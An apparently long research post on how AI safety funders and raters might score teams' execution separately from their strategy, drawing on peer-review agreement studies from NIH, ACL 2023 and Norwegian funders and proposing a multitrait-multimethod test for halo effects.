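A commenter on Kim's post argued that people often do better work on a project when the idea was theirs from start to finish and they are passionate about it. If so, how well a team executes depends partly on whose plan it is. A team might deserve 0.9 for execution on its own project and 0.6 on one that a funder designed, so a funder who relied on its record with its own projects would expect too much.

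Kim replied that this might depend on the person or the project. Newcomers to AI safety may not trust their own sense of what is valuable, and Kim had felt more confident pursuing research directions that came out of discussions with people whose judgment Kim trusted. A funder might also persuade someone that a problem matters, even if the idea came from elsewhere. The commenter had already mentioned a counterexample, the charity incubator AIM, which seems to do well by pairing founders with ideas other people developed. But AIM works mostly on causes such as global health, where founders can look at trial results before committing to an idea. In AI safety, they usually have only strategists' arguments to go on.

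The objection is strongest for Kim's pre-scoped projects, because applicants to the Alignment Project and Open Philanthropy's call could propose work they already believed in, provided it fit a fairly broad area. Both funders encouraged people new to the field to apply, so some applicants probably cared more about the mathematics or the money than about the funder's reasons. To gauge whether a team will stay committed, an assessor can look at what its members worked on before the money was available, which doesn't require believing in the plan.

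### Deciding what to do when the plan fails

A plan can also stop making sense halfway through. Suppose a team has a grant to test a method for monitoring AI agents, and developers then release new agents that the tests don't fit. The team has to redesign the tests, change the question or stop. By Steinhardt's account, Redwood spent months on approaches it should have abandoned much sooner. A funder who selected people only for their ability to follow instructions could fund the same mistake.

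Strategic judgment is therefore partly a matter of execution, and Coefficient Giving was right to include it in its governance criteria. The funder looks for people who make well-considered decisions under uncertainty or time pressure and explain their reasoning openly.

How much strategic judgment a team needs depends on the grant. UK AISI recommended four to six months for the projects it funded directly, and many plans will last that long. It pays monthly based on milestone reports, and sponsors may hold monthly calls with the researchers, so the team doesn't have to make every difficult decision alone, and the sponsor deserves some of the credit or blame for the results. An institute with unrestricted money, however, has to choose its own projects. Coefficient Giving sets a higher standard for such grants and expects the organization's future plans to stay close to its past successes.

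Two readers of Kim's post doubted that funders should separate strategists from grantmakers. A Coefficient Giving employee said that making grants is a good way to get feedback on a strategy, which is hard to get otherwise. A strategist who never dealt with applicants would lose that feedback. The other reader thought that even a very long strategy document might not convey everything its writer knew, so the writer should probably choose the grants too. Soares had a similar problem with MIRI's unwritten standards for good research. If assessors need the strategist's background knowledge to recognize a good applicant, whether someone can run the plan is a less self-contained question than Kim hopes.

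### Researchers whom the agenda excludes

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 21 areas were biased toward those its evaluators knew and weren't meant as a list of the most important ones. Two of the three daggered areas were conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI. But it also said there was an important possibility that none of the approaches under discussion would be sufficient for such systems. A researcher convinced of this would have faced the highest bar for the work they considered most urgent.

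MIRI's agent foundations research would probably have fallen into one of these areas or outside the call, which required projects to study large language models or offer insights that might plausibly transfer to them. Open Philanthropy may have thought such work less promising, harder to evaluate or poorly suited to an open call. Whatever the reason, a rejection would have been weak evidence about the researcher's ability.

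The funders left room for differing views. UK AISI's two goals are broad enough to include people who disagree about whether anyone can control a hostile AI system. Coefficient Giving expected many strong applicants to its governance call to disagree significantly with its staff, but it warned that familiarity with its general perspective would probably improve an applicant's chances.

A researcher who doesn't fit one funder's agenda could try another funder. But one of Kim's readers worried that people in AI safety grantmaking read much the same posts and spend time with the same people, so their bets may fail together. If that is right, funders' agendas may have the same gaps. Coefficient Giving has since moved staff time from the governance call toward identifying and filling gaps itself, so its own strategic views probably have more influence over what it funds.

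### Agreement after the disputed proposals are gone

These funders haven't published individual assessors' scores, and close agreement between those scores wouldn't show that the assessors had separated execution from theory of change. Suppose assessors G and H use the formula from the first section to rate four proposals, each worth 10 if its premise holds. They agree about every team, and both give the premise behind research on monitoring AI a 60% chance of being true. G also gives the premise of a treaty campaign 60%, but H gives it 10%.

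| Proposal | Execution | G's overall rating | H's overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring research, first team | 0.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Monitoring research, second team | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Treaty campaign, first team | 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Treaty campaign, second team | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

In an open call, G and H disagree about half the proposals. If the funder invites only monitoring research, they agree about every proposal, but only because they no longer see treaty campaigns. Neither has had to assume, for the sake of argument, anything they doubt. If H had also underrated the treaty teams because of a halo effect, the restricted call would have hidden that too.

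The choice of assessors can have the same effect. Open Philanthropy picked areas that its evaluators already knew, and people tend to know the areas they find promising. Such a panel probably includes few skeptics, which is also a limitation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track.

A strict first round could also make assessors agree less. UK AISI's panel saw only the 101 proposals, out of more than 800, that passed the first round, so it probably didn't see the weakest teams. People who can easily tell a good team from a hopeless one may still disagree about which of two good teams is better. Low agreement on that panel therefore wouldn't prove that its members were confusing the quality of the team with the quality of the plan.

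Kim's pre-scoped projects would allow a fairer comparison. A funder could show the same plan and applicants to people who think the plan is valuable and people who think it is useless, and ask both groups only which applicants could carry it out. So far funders have recruited assessors to choose grants, and they have had little reason to pay skeptics to rank applicants for projects the skeptics would never fund.

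## Scientific peer review that scores importance and rigour separately

AI safety funders rarely publish individual assessors' scores, so outsiders can't check how closely the assessors agree. Scientific reviewers produce a great many such scores, and several funders, conferences and journals ask them to rate a project's importance separately from its rigor. Rigor, meaning sound methods and well-supported claims, is close to output quality. Importance is close to relevance, except that scientists usually mean importance to their own field.

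On the available evidence, reviewers agree poorly about both rigor and importance, and their scores for the two overlap heavily without being identical. Much closer agreement about rigor than about importance would suggest that people can share a judgment of the work while disputing its value, but only if reviewers were making two different judgments rather than entering one general impression twice.

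### How NIH divides the judgment

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a very large public funder of medical research, applies a new review framework to most research grant applications due on or after 25 January 2025. NIH (2023) said it wanted reviewers to concentrate on whether a project should be done and whether it can be done. It reorganized five older criteria into three factors:

| Factor | Question for the reviewer | What it covers | Scale |
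|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the research | Should it be done? | Significance and innovation | 1 to 9 |
| Rigor and feasibility | Can it be done well? | Design, controls, sample size, analysis, timetable | 1 to 9 |
| Expertise and resources | Are the people and facilities in place? | Investigators and their institution | "Appropriate", or a gap that the reviewer describes |

The numerical scales run from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). Each reviewer also gives an overall impact score for how likely the project is to have a sustained, powerful influence on its field. Reviewers consider all three factors when setting that score, but NIH provides no formula for combining them, and an application can score well without being strong on everything.

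In its guide for reviewers, NIH (2025) defines a project's importance as the value it would have if it succeeded. Coefficient Giving and the Cooperative AI Foundation define it the same way in their calls for proposals. A reviewer who doubts the methods can still give the project a good score for importance.

NIH also used to score investigators and institutions from 1 to 9. It stopped because scientists complained that reputation, good or bad, had too much influence on the results. Reviewers now judge the team only on whether it can do the proposed project, which NIH hopes will reduce the halo effect of a famous name on the overall score.

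That number is also the one a donor to AI safety would most want. Someone choosing between two competent groups learns nothing if a reviewer calls both "appropriate". Reviewers have to explain a gap but can choose "appropriate" without comment, which gives busy reviewers an extra reason to choose it. If nearly everyone does, reviewers will agree almost all the time, but their agreement won't show that they can tell a good team from an average one.

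The two numerical factors also overlap in their definitions. Under importance, NIH asks reviewers to consider the rigor of the earlier research behind the proposal. Under feasibility, it asks whether an uncertain project's potential for major advances makes up for the uncertainty. Two reviewers who agree about a project's chance of success could therefore score its feasibility differently because they disagree about its importance.

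NIH doesn't seem to have published results on how reviewers use the new factors. The available evidence comes from the older system, in which reviewers gave separate scores for significance, innovation, approach, investigators and environment.

### What drives the overall score

In *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016) analyzed 123,707 applications for NIH's main research grant from fiscal years 2010 to 2013. They used regression to estimate how strongly each criterion predicted the overall impact score, holding the others constant. Approach, meaning the methods, was the strongest predictor, followed by significance. These two criteria also best predicted which applications NIH funded.

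This could mean that NIH's reviewers care more about rigor than importance, but it could also be because approach scores varied the most. A criterion can't explain differences in the overall score unless its own scores differ. The average application scored 4.3 for approach, 3.1 for significance, 2.3 for investigators and 2.0 for environment. Reviewers thought most applicants were good and worked in good places, so they needed other reasons to prefer one application to another.

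Theory of change would probably explain more of the variation in overall ratings of AI safety organizations, because raters disagree enormously about which strategies could reduce risk. A low weight on execution in a regression of those ratings wouldn't show that the raters considered execution unimportant.

The NIH averages also show all the criteria moving together. The table compares applications from different kinds of institution, with lower scores being better.

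| Institution | Approach | Significance | Investigators | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 30 with the most NIH funding | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Ranked below 200th | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| No previous NIH funding | 5.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

We would expect a poorly funded institution to score lower on environment. It's less clear why its scientists' proposals should also score lower on significance, since a question's importance doesn't depend on who asks it. Reviewers may have let an institution's standing influence their opinion of the question. Experienced scientists may also choose better questions, or explain more convincingly why they matter. We can't tell from the scores how much each explanation contributes. Eblen and colleagues had only the reviewers' average score on each criterion, so they couldn't check whether an individual reviewer's scores rose and fell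 together.

A smaller NIH program gives some idea of how distinct the criteria are. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award* covers applications from 2010 to 2017 for an award for early-career researchers. The overall score had a correlation of 0.78 with the score for the research plan and 0.49 with the score for the environment. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) All the criteria were positively correlated with one another, but the closest pair, mentor and environment, reached only 0.63. The evaluation suggests that strong mentors tend to work at strong institutions. If so, part of that correlation comes from a real link between the two qualities.

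Dividing a score into criteria doesn't necessarily remove bias. According to *NIH peer review*, differences in criterion scores fully accounted for the gap in overall impact scores between Black and white applicants, so the gap, whatever its cause, was already present in the separate scores. If an AI safety funder's assessors are prejudiced against a strategy, they may similarly express that prejudice through several moderate criticisms of the staff, methods and budget.

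### How closely grant reviewers agree

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reproduced NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. It found no agreement among reviewers about the quality of the applications, in either the scores or the written critiques. An application's result seemed to depend more on which reviewer got it than on what it proposed.

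In another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which NIH had funded. Agreement was low on every criterion in NIH's rubric. This is the most direct NIH evidence on whether reviewers agree about rigor and importance, and it doesn't suggest that they agree easily about rigor. Because the sample included both funded and unfunded proposals, the low agreement is harder to attribute to the proposals being too similar.

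NIH reviewers normally meet to discuss applications. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement before and after such meetings using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels, slightly worse than chance.

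A consensus reached in a meeting, such as the one among Open Philanthropy's advisors on MIRI, is therefore weak evidence about what other people would conclude. Someone who wants to know whether raters agree has to collect their scores before they talk to each other.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, found less discouraging results than the NIH experiments. It collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders and used 89,284 of the reviews in its main analysis. It measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications, as reviewers see them. For a single reviewer, this ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 depending on the funder, while a common threshold for good reliability is 0.75.

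Averaging several independent reviews helps, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.25, the average score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.50, and the average from nine has a reliability of 0.75. At the Norwegian funders' actual values of r, reaching 0.75 would take between 8 and 14 reviewers per application. By this standard, the 10 to 20 people Wiblin proposed to survey about MIRI were about the right number. The one or two managers who looked at most Long-Term Future Fund applications were far too few to produce a reliable score.

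The figure also gives a benchmark for comparing raters with different worldviews. If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, the scores of two reviewers from the same pool will correlate at only about 0.25. A donor who found the same correlation between a skeptic's and a supporter's ratings of execution would have no reason to attribute their disagreement to their worldviews.

Reliability also depends on how much the applications differ. The Foundation Dam, one of the four funders, had the smallest average disagreement between reviewers but also the lowest reliability, because its scores were so close together that even small disagreements could change the applications' ranking. A guide limited to respected AI safety groups would have the same problem.

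Three of the Norwegian funders have used separate criteria for excellence, impact and implementation since 2019. But Hesselberg and colleagues analyzed only the overall or combined scores, so this large dataset hasn't yet shown whether reviewers agree more about a project's implementation than about its impact.

### Why they disagree

Reviewers disagreed mostly because they reacted differently to particular applications, for example by applying the same criterion differently to one proposal. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted every score for the reviewer's general strictness, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%.

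An earlier trial at the Foundation Dam fits this explanation (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*). It randomly assigned 42 reviewers to receive either general information about past scoring or a detailed comparison of their own scores with the committee's. The comparison didn't bring reviewers' scores for proposals closer together. It could correct a reviewer who scored every proposal too generously, but not one who misunderstood a particular project.

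The trial's background also includes an experiment by Sattler and colleagues, in which reviewers who took an online course reached an intraclass correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.61 for those who received written instructions. The reviewers assigned numbers to descriptions written to match specific points on the scale, rather than rating actual proposals. People can learn what each score means fairly easily, but it is harder to decide which score a real project deserves.

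In the 2026 study, reviewers whom funders had chosen for their subject knowledge disagreed about 15% more than others, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Experts may notice more of the issues on which informed people reasonably differ, or funders may send them the hardest applications. Disagreement was about 6% lower in in-depth reviews, for which reviewers had greater responsibility. These effects are small, but they suggest that an AI safety funder shouldn't expect specialists to agree just because they know more. Specialists are also the most likely to have their own research agendas.

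Reviewers agree more often that an application is weak than that it is excellent. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* used a hypothetical funding cutoff and found that pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. This is partly because the poorer applications covered a much wider range of scores, so two reviewers could give one very different scores and still both reject it.

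### Soundness and excitement at ACL 2023

The annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is a leading conference on how computers process language. In 2023 its program chairs replaced the usual overall recommendation with separate scores for soundness and excitement. They explained that solid papers had been losing out because reviewers found them unsurprising or too specialized, and that a single score inevitably mixes such preferences with judgments of the work.

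The chairs called the problem the "meh" review, in which a reviewer finds nothing seriously wrong with a paper but gives it a middling score. In an earlier survey, 54% of reviewers remembered papers that were in the right area but on a subject that didn't interest them. With separate scores, a reviewer could rate such a paper as sound but dull. Its authors would then know they had an unsympathetic reader, rather than thinking they needed to redo the work.

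Excitement differs somewhat from a judgment about theory of change, because it can reflect a reviewer's own research agenda, a sense of novelty, or how useful the paper would be to that reviewer. But the chairs separated it from soundness for much the same reason a funder might separate relevance from execution. They expected authors to be able to argue productively about soundness, but thought it mostly pointless for authors to tell reviewers that their tastes were wrong.

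*Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) analyzes agreement on 3,847 papers with three reviewers each. It calculates alpha from the full scores, then repeats the analysis after reducing each score to a yes or no (sound or unsound, exciting or unexciting). Raw agreement is the share of papers on which the reviewers gave the same yes-or-no answer.

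| Measure | Soundness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, all papers | 54% | 44% |
| Raw agreement, accepted papers | 77% | 37% |
| Raw agreement, rejected papers | 37% | 50% |
| Alpha from yes-or-no answers, all papers | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Alpha from full scores, all papers | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The alphas are practically identical, and they are the better comparison because they correct for chance agreement. The chairs, however, pointed to the accepted papers, where raw agreement was about twice as high for soundness, and took this as a sign that it helps to ask more specific questions with more objective criteria.

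To see why, suppose three reviewers answer at random, but each calls 90% of papers sound and 50% exciting. All three will agree about soundness on 73% of papers (0.9³ + 0.1³) and about excitement on 25% (0.5³ + 0.5³). Answers about soundness are especially lopsided for accepted papers because the chairs had already rejected most of the papers that reviewers considered unsound. Among accepted papers, alpha for the yes-or-no answers was only 0.03 for soundness and 0.09 for excitement. Among rejected papers, raw agreement was higher for excitement than for soundness because reviewers mostly agreed that those papers were unexciting.

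So after correcting for chance, ACL's reviewers did not agree more about rigor than about importance. Asking two questions also didn't noticeably improve agreement over asking one. The chairs checked two related conferences that used a single overall recommendation and found alphas of 0.32 at EMNLP 2022 and 0.35 at EACL 2023.

The chairs thought agreement might improve as reviewers got used to the system, since many were confused about what the scores meant. They also doubted that high agreement about excitement was desirable, because a field where everyone is interested in the same things may be stagnating. A donor could likewise doubt that high agreement about AI safety strategies is desirable. This reasoning doesn't justify low agreement about soundness, which the chairs had expected reviewers to judge more objectively.

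### Whether the two ACL scores were distinct

Soundness and excitement scores correlated at 0.68 across reviews. The chairs found this unsurprising, since few people get excited about unsound work. It could also reflect a halo effect, and the correlation alone can't show how much each contributes.

On the same form, reviewers also rated reproducibility, or how easily someone else could repeat the work. This is a matter of craft, so we might expect it to correlate more with soundness than with excitement, but the correlations were almost the same, at 0.29 and 0.26. Soundness correlated much more strongly with excitement than with reproducibility. These results don't prove a halo effect, since reproducibility may be a narrow quality that depends on things like whether the authors shared their code, but they give little support to the idea that soundness measured craft alone.

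The wording of the soundness question may have contributed. The *ACL'23 Peer Review Form* told reviewers not to consider novelty or excitement when scoring soundness. But the question, under the heading "Overall Recommendation", was whether the paper should be accepted to any of the conference's venues. Reviewers who wanted to keep a boring paper out had a reason to call it unsound. A funder who asks whether a team is "good enough to fund" would invite the same mistake.

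Soundness scores also depended on the reviewer's expertise. When a paper dealt with a language other than English, reviewers who worked on that language were about 11% more likely to rate it at least 3 out of 5 for soundness than reviewers who didn't. The outsiders were also about 5% more likely to report high confidence in their reviews. Specialists may have been too kind to work in their own area, or outsiders may have mistaken unfamiliar methods for bad ones. Soares would have recognized the second possibility from MIRI's experience with academic reviewers. In either case, a funder couldn't rely on low reported confidence to identify the least informed raters.

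The soundness and excitement scores did differ enough to be useful. The chairs intended to publish any sound paper somewhere, usually in a companion publication called Findings, and to reserve the main conference for sound papers that were also exciting. All three reviewers judged the work sound for 88% of main-conference papers, but 39% of those papers had one reviewer who found them unexciting. In Findings, 37% of papers excited only one of their three reviewers. A single score would probably have made some of these papers look mediocre.

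Decisions didn't follow the intended rule exactly. With the chairs' recommendations held constant, an extra point of average soundness roughly doubled a paper's odds of getting into either venue rather than being rejected. An extra point of excitement multiplied the odds of getting into Findings by 1.84 but barely changed the odds for the main conference, the reverse of what the policy implies. The most likely reason is that the chairs had already taken excitement into account in their recommendations, so the scores added little. Rogers and colleagues warned that the high correlation between the two scores makes these estimates unreliable.

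More than 80% of the chairs, reviewers and authors who answered a survey supported the change or didn't object to it, though over a third of the authors thought it could have been done better. EMNLP 2023 kept the two scores. A more recent ACL form, quoted in *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026), also has both and adds an overall assessment. It defines soundness more carefully, as whether a paper states its claims clearly and supports them adequately. But a reviewer can still give a 1, the lowest soundness score, to a paper that "is not relevant to ACL", so someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the experiment was bad or the topic was wrong for ACL.

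### Similar scores at other conferences

Other conferences in computing and neuroscience also collect several scores per review, and none of the published figures suggests that reviewers easily agree on any one criterion. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reports that reviewers at NeurIPS 2016 disagreed at rates between 25% and 30%, and that 35–40% of pairs of criterion scores were ties. At a 2023 conference on computational neuroscience, 589 reviewers scored 527 abstracts for impact and clarity. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.16 between the scores of pairs of reviewers who rated the same abstract.

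ICLR, another machine-learning conference, has reviewers rate soundness, contribution and presentation separately from their overall rating. Contribution is fairly close to importance, so these records could provide a much larger test than ACL's. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) uses 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 but focuses on the overall rating. It argues that the same average means different things in different research areas. If that is true within machine learning, a donor should be wary of comparing a 7 for an interpretability lab with a 7 for a lobbying group, even when both are supposed to measure only execution.

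### eLife's words and the Unjournal's percentiles

eLife, a journal of biology and medicine, uses words instead of numbers. Its editors and reviewers write a short assessment of each paper, rating its significance as landmark, fundamental, important, valuable or useful. They rate the strength of its evidence as exceptional, compelling, convincing, solid, incomplete or inadequate. A paper can therefore be "fundamental" with "incomplete" evidence, or merely "useful" with "compelling" evidence. eLife doesn't add the two ratings together, so readers can decide for themselves how much each one matters.

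The published assessments can't show whether reviewers agree more about evidence than about significance. Reviewers and editors consult each other and settle on shared wording, which hides their individual opinions, and the NIH panels show how much those could have differed. The assessments could show how often the two ratings diverge, but a count would need careful interpretation. The evidence scale goes down to "inadequate", while the lowest significance rating is "useful", which is still positive, and editors have already chosen which papers to review. This leaves little room for low significance ratings, so the two ratings might correlate weakly even if reviewers let one influence the other.

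The Unjournal's reviews more closely resemble ratings of AI safety organizations. It pays experts to evaluate research that could help people decide which global problems to work on and how, much of it in economics and other social sciences. Evaluators rate a paper's methods separately from its relevance to global priorities. Each rating is a percentile from 0 to 100 relative to other serious research, and evaluators add a range to show how uncertain they are.

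These ranges avoid the ambiguity of Mowshowitz's confidence labels. An Unjournal evaluator who knows little about a paper's statistical method can give the method a middling rating with a wide range, and still give a narrow range for the paper's relevance. Because the Unjournal publishes each evaluator's ratings, outsiders can also compare them. But each paper typically has only two or three evaluators, and the Unjournal's staff choose papers partly for their relevance. This selection narrows the differences in relevance between papers, much as a targeted funding call does, so even a large gap between evaluators' agreement on methods and their agreement on relevance would be hard to interpret.

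### From papers and proposals to organizations

Studies of peer review provide evidence about the quality of outputs and plans, but almost none about management. Reviewers of a paper can all read the same finished text, whereas an organization is still changing, and much of what determines its execution quality happens out of sight. ACL's form has nothing like a question about whether a lab retains its staff or is honest with its funders. NIH's old scores for investigators and environment came closest, but they were mostly clustered near the top of the scale and mainly described credentials and facilities.

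Scientific reviewers are also usually less familiar with the people they judge. ACL hid authors' names, and in about 91% of reviews the reviewer reported having no idea who the authors were. In AI safety, raters often know the staff personally, which could help them agree about management but also lets friendship or resentment affect every score.

The biggest difference is how deeply raters disagree about importance. A language researcher who finds a paper dull still thinks language research is worth doing, and NIH's reviewers all want to understand disease. Raters of AI safety organizations may believe a group's whole strategy is useless or dangerous. They would probably agree less about relevance than ACL's reviewers agreed about excitement, so their ratings could show a gap between relevance and execution that ACL's data don't. But stronger feelings about strategy could also distort their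 ratings of execution more, which might keep the gap small.

These systems also did not ask reviewers to accept a premise they rejected. ACL told reviewers to ignore their excitement, which is easier than supposing that a strategy they consider hopeless would work. NIH asks reviewers to suppose that a project succeeds, but only when they judge its importance.

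## How to test whether raters keep the two judgments apart

At ACL 2023, reviewers' scores for soundness and excitement correlated at 0.68, and nobody could tell how much of the correlation came from a halo effect. A funder who asked raters to score AI safety organizations separately on execution quality and theory of change would have the same difficulty, because raters can base both scores on one overall impression.

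If raters keep the two judgments apart, raters with opposed worldviews should agree about which organizations execute well, and no rater's execution scores should simply follow that rater's opinion of the strategies. Neither result is enough alone, because two raters could agree about execution because they like the same strategies, and a rater's execution scores could be unrelated to strategy because they are random.

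### From the halo effect to a test

Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, gave an early account of the halo effect. His 1915 study of employees at two large companies had found that ratings of intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were highly and about equally correlated. The raters seemed to think of each person as generally good or generally inferior and to let that feeling affect every score. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old textbook, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those of physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character.

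A correlation of 0.51 between intelligence and physique looks too high, but Thorndike had only common sense to tell him what the true figure should be. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a clear demonstration requires measuring several qualities, each in several ways. Researchers then compare all the correlations in a single table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A "method" can be a written test, an interview, or a rater. Psychologists still use the approach widely, although Marsh et al. describe separating traits from methods as a continuing struggle.

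For two people who rate both execution and strategy, the four criteria come to roughly this:

1. The two raters' execution scores should correlate clearly above zero.
2. That correlation should be higher than the one between one rater's execution scores and the other's strategy scores.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation between each rater's own execution and strategy scores.
4. The qualities should be related in a similar way for every rater. This needs at least three qualities, for example output, management and strategy.

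Campbell and Fiske call the first of these convergent validity, meaning separate measurements of the same thing agree. The others concern discriminant validity, meaning measurements of different things differ.

The raters need opposed worldviews because agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity, while agreement between very similar methods shows only reliability. Two raters who share a worldview count as similar methods, so their agreement about a team could come from their shared beliefs.

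The third criterion is hard to meet, and it would not be unusual for raters of AI safety organizations to fail it. In most of the studies that Campbell and Fiske examined, the method explained more of the variation in scores than the quality it was supposed to measure. They cite a 1937 study of the halo effect by Chi, in which different raters' scores for the same quality generally correlated no more highly than one rater's scores for different qualities.

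Failure can also mean the two qualities aren't distinct. In 1936, R. L. Thorndike compared tests of "social intelligence" with tests of general mental ability. Three of the social intelligence tests correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, and at 0.29 to 0.48 with the general tests. These results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability. If execution scores showed the same pattern even among careful raters, "execution" might not be one thing that people can measure apart from strategy.

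Some parts of execution might still pass. Campbell and Fiske's best data came from 124 clinical psychology students, rated on 22 traits by both teammates and assessment staff. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.82 for talkativeness but only 0.26 for conscientiousness. People can hear someone talk, but they have to infer conscientiousness from scattered evidence. Raters may similarly agree more about an organization's papers than about its management, so it would be better to test the parts of execution separately.

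### An example with 20 organizations

Suppose raters J and K each give 20 organizations a score for strategy and a conditional rating of execution. J thinks technical research can make AI safe in time and that campaigns for a treaty are hopeless, while K thinks the reverse. The table shows two possible sets of results.

| Scores compared | Separation holds | Separation fails |
|---|---|---|
| J's execution with K's execution | 0.7 | 0.3 |
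| J's execution with J's strategy | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| K's execution with K's strategy | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Either rater's execution with the other's strategy | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| J's strategy with K's strategy | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows whether J and K disagree about strategy. If it showed 0.9, they would be a poor pair for the test, even if they believed their worldviews were very different.

In the first set of results, J's strategy scores account for about 9% of the variation in J's execution scores (0.3 squared), and K ranks the teams mostly as J does, so a donor who shares J's worldview could use K's execution scores. In the second set, strategy scores account for 64% of the variation, so K's execution score for a technical lab mostly reflects K's doubts about technical research.

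Twenty organizations and two raters are too few to show whether raters keep the two judgments apart. With 20 organizations, the 95% confidence interval for a measured correlation of 0.7 runs from 0.37 to 0.87, and for 0.3 it runs from −0.16 to 0.66, so the two intervals overlap. With 100 organizations they wouldn't, but few raters know that many AI safety organizations well enough to score them.

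Individual raters are also unlikely to reach 0.7, given that a single review at the Norwegian research funders had a reliability of about 0.25. Averaging would help. If single ratings of execution were that reliable, and raters on J's side disagreed with raters on K's side no more than with each other, the average scores of seven raters from each side would correlate at 0.7. Averaging reduces random error but not a halo effect that everyone on one side shares. If all seven skeptics mark down the same teams' execution because they dislike the plan, those teams' average scores will still be too low.

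The organizations must also vary in quality. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) examined real reviews of the complete range of submissions to two American grant programs. It warns that estimates of reviewer agreement tend to be about zero when they cover only the best proposals. A test should therefore include organizations that funders have rejected, not just well-regarded groups from a donor guide.

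### Two results that could mislead

J and K might agree about execution because they have heard the same gossip. AI safety is a small field, and perhaps neither rater has seen an organization's work closely.

The matrix can reveal one kind of reputation effect. If both raters have heard that a lab is "excellent", they may raise their scores for its strategy as well as its execution. J's execution scores would then correlate more strongly with K's strategy scores, for instance at 0.6 instead of 0.2. A correlation of 0.7 between their execution scores would then be weaker evidence that they had judged execution separately, because their scores for different qualities would correlate almost as strongly.

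This test can't detect a shared rumor that concerns only execution. If a former employee has told both raters, J and K, that a group's managers are chaotic, only their execution scores will move together. To catch this, the organizer has to ask raters where their opinions came from or give them separate evidence. For example, J could interview the staff while K reads the project reports.

Campbell and Fiske had a milder version of this problem with the psychology students. The assessment staff saw the students' ratings of themselves and each other before finalizing the staff ratings. Campbell and Fiske presumed that this had little influence because the staff had so much other evidence, but they gave the most weight to the comparison between self-ratings and teammates' ratings, which were made entirely separately. For assertiveness, staff ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at 0.71,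 while teammates' ratings and self-ratings correlated at 0.46.

A high correlation between a rater's own execution and strategy scores can also mislead, because it may come from a halo effect or from capable people really choosing better plans. Suppose J's two scores correlate at 0.6. K, who doesn't share J's taste in strategy, can help to explain why. If K's execution scores also correlate with J's strategy scores at about 0.6, then even someone who dislikes those plans thinks they have attracted the better teams, and a halo effect isn't needed to explain J's scores. If K's execution scores are unrelated to J's strategy scores, J's high correlation is probably mostly halo. Campbell and Fiske use the gap between two such correlations to measure how much a method distorts its scores. In the table above, the gap is 0.1 when raters keep the two judgments apart and 0.6 when they don't.

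Choosing a foolish plan can be fair evidence of poor judgment, but raters are supposed to leave that inference out of a conditional rating. The test is therefore right to count a rating that includes it as a failure to keep the two judgments apart.

Comparing ratings with objective measures can also help. Campbell and Fiske report a study by Mayo of 166 people whose peers had rated their intelligence and effort. The two ratings correlated at 0.66, but objective measures of the same two qualities correlated at only 0.10, so much of the 0.66 was probably halo. The peers' ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.46 with measured intelligence, but just as highly with measured effort. The peers could apparently tell who was impressive, but not whether the person was intelligent or hardworking. For an AI safety organization, similar measures might include missed deadlines, staff turnover and errors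 that others later found in its papers.

### The nearest thing to a test so far

No published study appears to have run this comparison on AI safety organizations. The closest is probably *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022), in which six researchers estimated the relative value of nine grants, including grants to MIRI and Ought. Five researchers first made estimates using two methods, comparing pairs of grants and comparing grants within categories. The sixth only compared pairs. After an hour's discussion, which one researcher followed only through the notes, all six estimated again.

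Sempere was very surprised by how often one person's two initial estimates for the same grant, both given as ranges, didn't overlap at all. His earlier exercise, *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), had also found that people contradicted themselves and that researchers sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude. If individual raters are this inconsistent, a low correlation between J and K may have little to do with worldviews.

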